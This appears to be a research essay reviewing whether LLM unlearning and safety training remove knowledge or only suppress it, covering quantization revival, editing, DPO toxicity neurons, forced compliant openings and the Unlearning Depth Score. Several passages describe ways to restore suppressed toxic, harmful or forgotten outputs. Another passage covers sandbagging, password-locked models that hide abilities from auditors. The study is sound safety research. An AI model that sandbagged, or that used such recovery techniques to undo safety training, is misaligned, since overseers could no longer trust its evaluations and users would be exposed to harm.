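When rounding a model's weights revives unlearned text, it shows that the text was recoverable from the weights, but not that the unlearned model was still computing the answer and suppressing it. Weights can contain information that the model doesn't use. If someone shuffled a model's weights according to a fixed rule, the shuffled model would produce gibberish, but anyone who knew the rule could restore the original, including its ability to recite novels. Rounding can similarly restore the old computation by removing a small update to the weights. For a copyright holder, it may be enough to know that the text is recoverable.

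A model's failure to answer is weak evidence that it has lost the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* derives an upper bound on the information about a fact in the model's output and a lower bound on the information in its internal representations. Changing the decoder can push the upper bound close to zero without changing the lower bound, which depends only on the backbone. But most unlearning methods also change the backbone, so researchers still have to measure how much each unlearned model retains.

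The MUSE results satisfy the second premise, since several quantized unlearned models recited far more of the Harry Potter novels than the quantized retrained model did. Sandbagging and refusal have no retrained model for comparison. For sandbagging, the best score that guessing could produce can serve as the baseline. Refusal is harder, because switching from refusing to complying is a single yes-or-no change that noise can cause by chance. The model's reply may prove that it knew the content, but the switch alone is little evidence about how training had suppressed it.

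The first premise does not quite hold when an experimenter picks the best of many noised copies by test score. Choosing one copy out of K adds at most log₂K bits, or about 9 bits for the 500 copies that Tice and colleagues tested. On 100 four-option questions, 9 bits could raise a guesser's expected score from 25% to at most about 41%. They could not produce a page of a novel, because at a perplexity of 8 each token carries 3 bits, and a passage of 100 tokens requires about 300 bits.

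Ordinary quantization involves no such selection. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, which would add information if it came from the forget set, but general prose should not. A procedure like *Q-realign* violates the first premise because it fits the quantization to harmful prompts, so a change in behavior may partly come from information in those prompts.

If a perturbation revives nothing, that doesn't show that training removed the knowledge. The suppression may have survived, or the perturbation may have destroyed the knowledge itself. The latter is realistic for obscure facts. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested four models with their activations rounded to 4 bits. Each model lost 6–9% of the correct answers that all three other models also got right, but 43–51% of those that no other model got right. The difference remained large among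 answers given with similar confidence. Forget sets often consist of obscure material, such as facts about invented authors, so rounding could destroy the knowledge that a test is meant to detect.

### Do newly taught facts also vanish?

Small updates are common in all kinds of fine-tuning. If suppression were especially fragile, updates that add a behavior should survive rounding better than updates that hide one.

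An experiment in *DAQ* suggests otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on conversations in a distinctive style, then rounded its weights to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. They scored style from 0 to 2, giving the base model 0.215 and the fine-tuned model 1.709. Simple rounding with a separate scaling factor for each block of weights lowered the score to 1.081, removing 42% of what fine-tuning had added. AWQ, another quantization method, removed 21%. General ability stayed about the same with both methods.

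The researchers then searched for scales that kept the rounded weights as close as possible to the fine-tuned ones. In the most extreme case, the total rounding error fell by about 40%, but the style score dropped to 0.260, almost as low as the base model's. A larger random error can't explain this drop. DeepSeek had released the base model in FP8, so its weights already sat on an FP8 grid, and the best-fitting scales were probably close to the original ones. Rounding would then have returned many weights to their old values. It seems to have cancelled the fine-tuning update here, but the conditions were unusually favorable to that.

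Facts inserted by knowledge editing give a broader comparison. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (*Composable Interventions for Language Models*, 2024) edited batches of 50 facts into Llama-3 8B and quantized the model to 4 bits, either before or after editing. When they quantized first, they quantized again after editing. One of their editors was MEMIT, which writes facts directly into the feed-forward weights of a few layers. The table gives edit success, from 0 to 1, calculated from their published error scores. The last column gives edit success for the same editors combined with RMU unlearning instead of quantization, and shows that the edits usually work.

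| Editor | AWQ, better and worse order | GPTQ, better and worse order | RMU, better and worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.79, 0.43 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| MEMIT | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| LoRA | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.58, 0.21 | 1.00, 1.00 |

New facts mostly survived AWQ but not GPTQ, even in the better order, which for GPTQ was generally to edit first. LoRA edits lost more than 40% of their success with GPTQ. The loss was also clear on rephrased questions, where LoRA edits scored at best 0.41 with GPTQ, compared with 0.71 with RMU.

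Update size doesn't explain these differences. Fine-tuning used only 25 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With an optimizer like AdamW, that would move a weight by at most about 0.00025, a quarter of a narrow 4-bit bin, yet these edits scored at least 0.95 with AWQ. LoRA used 70 steps at a learning rate 500 times higher, and its edits did worse than the fine-tuning edits under GPTQ. LoRA also changed different matrices, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the fine-tuning edits are another case of very small updates surviving 4-bit rounding.

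Forgetting can survive AWQ too. In the same study, models that combined AWQ and RMU, in either order, scored about 27% on WMDP, which is close to guessing. Whether a behavior survives therefore seems to depend on the training method and the quantizer, as well as on whether training added or suppressed the behavior.

Editing a new fact into a model can also leave the old one recoverable. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a mask that sets selected weights in an edited layer to zero. On GPT-2 XL, one shared mask reversed more than 70% of MEMIT edits for most types of relation and brought the model's output probabilities closer to those of the original model. Unlike random noise, a trained mask can contain information about how to undo edits. Even so, the result suggests that an edited model often keeps what it needs to produce the old answer.

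### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), is a major source of the idea that suppression leaves the old computation in place. They trained small transformers to count how often a letter appears in a string, so that they knew exactly which ability each model had. In the main experiment, a model that had mostly learned to count the letter *a* then learned to count *b* from strings containing one more *b* than *a*, so it could solve the new task by counting *a* and adding one.

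The original computation largely survived fine-tuning. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still read the number of *a*'s in the input from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the small step that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper".

However, the setup favors wrappers because the old ability is useful for the new task. Unlearning is meant to remove old knowledge, and it directly penalizes signs of that knowledge. In models that Jain and colleagues built by hand, a higher learning rate changed the attention pattern itself when the shortcut couldn't solve the new task.

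Jain and colleagues' second experiment is closer to unlearning. They trained small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. The control model was never trained on a story with a twist. They then trained all the models to write twists and measured the percentage of stories that had one. The table compares the control with the two fine-tuned models that started at the same level.

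| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This comparison tests more than revival does. All three models look equally unable to write twists, but those that once had the ability regain it sooner. The numbers are uncertain because each percentage probably comes from about 16 stories, since all but one of the 28 in the full results match a whole number of stories out of 16. If so, at 30 steps the model in the first row wrote nine stories with a twist and the control wrote five, a difference that could easily be chance.

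Two other results strengthen the case. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes could still detect twists in the fine-tuned models' activations, especially after training at the lower rate. This shows that the information was available inside the model, but not that the model was using it to write.

Filtering out the twist stories before pretraining gives a cleaner control than the retrained models in MUSE, which only skipped the forget set during fine-tuning. Distillation could provide another control, because a newly initialized network trained only on the unlearned model's outputs would not directly inherit any hidden computation. If the unlearned model then relearned much faster than the distilled one, that would suggest it had kept something that didn't show in its outputs.

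### Toxicity that training bypasses

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in a real language model, GPT-2 medium. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor one over the other, reduced the toxicity of its output on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

To find out how, they treated each feed-forward block as a sum:

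output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the activation entering the block and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it activates, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the output. Some value vectors strongly promote insults and obscenities.

DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted x, so it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Lee, Bai and colleagues then multiplied seven toxic key vectors by 10, making those neurons easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

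Scaling the neurons made the DPO-trained GPT-2 more toxic, which shows that it could still produce toxic language, but the scaling didn't simply reverse the training. The researchers chose the neurons with a toxicity classifier, so the same scaling might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. Applying it to the original model would show how much of the rise came from undoing DPO.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) tested the explanation on four models. In each original model, the researchers set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this change should have reproduced most of its effect. The table gives the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that each intervention achieved, calculated from the paper's scores.

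| Model | 256 toxic neurons | Subtracting one toxicity direction | Four large groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 70% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 50% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, about half of which push toward toxicity after DPO and half away from it. The four groups in the last column contain only neurons that pushed away from toxicity, which helps explain why they sometimes outdid DPO.

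Both studies can be right, because amplifying seven neurons may be enough to bring toxicity back even if training suppressed it mostly by other means. An intervention can restore a behavior without showing what training changed. The same caution applies when experimenters restore an ability by resetting one direction in the activations, as Tan, Le and Williams-King did with sandbagging models.

Yang and colleagues' results support the view that suppression makes small changes and leaves most of the original computation intact. But these changes are spread throughout the network, which is evidence against thinking of suppression as a separate layer. They aren't necessarily fragile either, since many small trained shifts can add up to more than the random error from rounding.

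### Suppression in the opening words

Another version of the thin-layer claim is that suppression acts on the first few words of the answer. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. A model trained this way might refuse because it starts with an apology, yet continue a harmful answer if someone else writes the opening.

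Kaya's forced-start test supports part of this. Even at full precision, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content far more often when given a compliant opening than when it wrote its own. But by the judge's count, which was probably too low, it still produced harmful content in only a minority of cases, so its refusal can't depend on the opening alone.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found a similar effect in unlearning. The researchers asked about an invented author whose full name the model was supposed to have forgotten. They then supplied the answer up to the missing name, beginning with "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City". With this prompt, leakage of the correct name was about 0.9 throughout unlearning, well above the rate for the question alone. The added words repeat details from the question and don't contain the name, so the model must have retained the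 name.

This is better evidence of intact computation than a behavior that returns after the weights are rounded, because the researchers changed no weights. The unlearned model produced the name once it no longer had to write the standard opening. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern shared by many answers. The researchers connect this with relearning from harmless text, which could restore the pattern even though the text contains none of the forgotten facts.

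The result is also relevant to studies that used TOFU, another dataset of invented authors, and found that little returned after quantization. Those studies used different models and settings, so they may have removed more information. But a score that doesn't change after quantization isn't enough to conclude that a model has lost an author's name.

### Measuring what remains inside

Lee, Kim and Jo developed a more general test, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which doesn't require guessing the right prompt. They run the target model on a question and its correct answer. At one layer, they replace the target model's activations with those of another model at the positions that predict the answer. If the replacements don't encode the knowledge, the target model's later layers should assign the answer a lower log-probability.

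They first take the replacements from the retrained model. For layer l, let A_l be the resulting drop in the answer's average log-probability. They then take the replacements from the unlearned model and call that drop B_l. The score for one question is

UDS = Σ A_l · min(1, max(0, B_l / A_l)) / Σ A_l

where the sums cover layers with A_l above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the target model can read the answer from the unlearned model's activations as well as from its own. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as those of a model that never saw the data.

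Lee, Kim and Jo checked UDS on models trained without 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. The last score had to be 1 because that model was also the reference, but the first two are good evidence that UDS measures the amount of missing knowledge. UDS also distinguished models trained with the forget set from those trained without it better than the 19 other measures they compared, with a score of 0.971, where 1 is perfect.

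UDS tests something slightly different from the thin-layer claim, because it uses the target model to decode the fact. The target model's later layers might recover a fact that the unlearned model's later layers can no longer use, which would make the unlearned model look more capable than it is. Or unlearning might have moved the fact into a form that only the unlearned model can decode, which would look like erasure. Sadhu and colleagues' Circuit Attribution Divergence has a different weakness, which is that it measures how much a circuit changed but not what can still be decoded from it.

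Earlier studies found that models retained knowledge they had been trained to forget. Lee, Kim and Jo cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which fine-tuning changed how strongly neurons in the final layers activated but left their value vectors intact, much as in the toxicity experiments. Other researchers decoded forgotten answers from intermediate layers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* therefore classifies most gradient-based unlearning as behavioral suppression, which should work against someone who can only send ordinary prompts.

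### How quickly does the ability return with training?

Lee, Kim and Jo also trained their unlearned models on the forget set again for one epoch. They gave the same training to the retrained model, which had never seen this data, and compared how much each model's scores changed. The comparison value is 1 if the changes are equal and 0 if they are completely different. It was 0.77 and 0.61 for the two memorization measures that quantization barely affected. For ROUGE, it was only 0.20, which means one model's score changed about nine times as much as the other's.

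Many of these models therefore looked stable under rounding but responded to training differently from models without the knowledge. The published averages don't show which model changed more. A faster rise in the unlearned model would suggest remaining knowledge, while a slower one could mean that unlearning had made the material harder to relearn. Lee, Kim and Jo treat the difference mainly as a weakness of the scoring methods, since UDS itself had a value of 0.90.

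Taylor and colleagues unlocked password-locked models with a single correct demonstration, which is a much clearer case of fast recovery. One worked example can't teach a model to solve a whole benchmark, so the models must already have had the ability.

Only some kinds of training removed the password lock. Fine-tuning on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging didn't, and neither did training them not to refuse. Honest models also sometimes improved after a demonstration, so recovering performance worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Even when the auditors could train the models, they classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to break than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

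Noise had restored only about a fifth of the hidden performance in the same kind of model. The difference makes sense geometrically, because random noise of total length L moves a model only about L/√n along any particular direction, where n is the number of weights. With 70 billion weights, √n is about 265,000. Training can move the weights directly in the direction that removes the suppression. Suppression that training removes easily can therefore still be fairly robust to noise.

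### Is the suppression weaker than the ability?

The best general reason to expect suppression to be weak comes from research on why quantization works. A model's 16-bit and NVFP4 weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.996, which implies a rounding error about 9% as large as the weights. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares pretrained models with randomly initialized ones that have similar weight errors, and finds that errors grow more slowly from layer to layer in the pretrained models. Pretraining seems to make a model's computation resistant to small disturbances. A brief round of suppression training may not have the same effect, so the suppression could fail first.

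This explanation fits the recovery on MUSE and the loss of style in DeepSeek-V3. It may also explain why general ability usually survives when a newly trained behavior weakens. But it doesn't always hold. The MUSE model also learned the Harry Potter novels through brief fine-tuning, yet most of its verbatim memory of them survived rounding. Some facts edited into Llama-3 8B with 25 training steps survived too, while 4-bit activations erased many obscure facts that models had learned in pretraining.

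Forgotten text can return after rounding even if suppression isn't unusually shallow, because rounding disturbs whatever a model encodes weakly, whether that is a fact, a style or a restriction. Sometimes the restriction is the sturdier part. For example, rounding didn't undo NPO's effect on Llama's knowledge of WMDP biology, or the effect of Fang and colleagues' KUDA on the Harry Potter novels. Kaya found that reversing the rounding error tended to reverse its effect on refusal, which also counts against a fragile layer.

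Robust suppression can leave knowledge intact, as LUNAR's seems to on WMDP biology. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, the right opening words could still elicit the author's name. The computation remained in these cases, but calling the suppression "thin" is misleading if it implies that any disturbance will expose that computation. Whether NPO leaves the computation intact on WMDP is an open question, because neither the rounding test nor a multiple-choice score can distinguish a model that has lost the biology from one that reliably withholds it.
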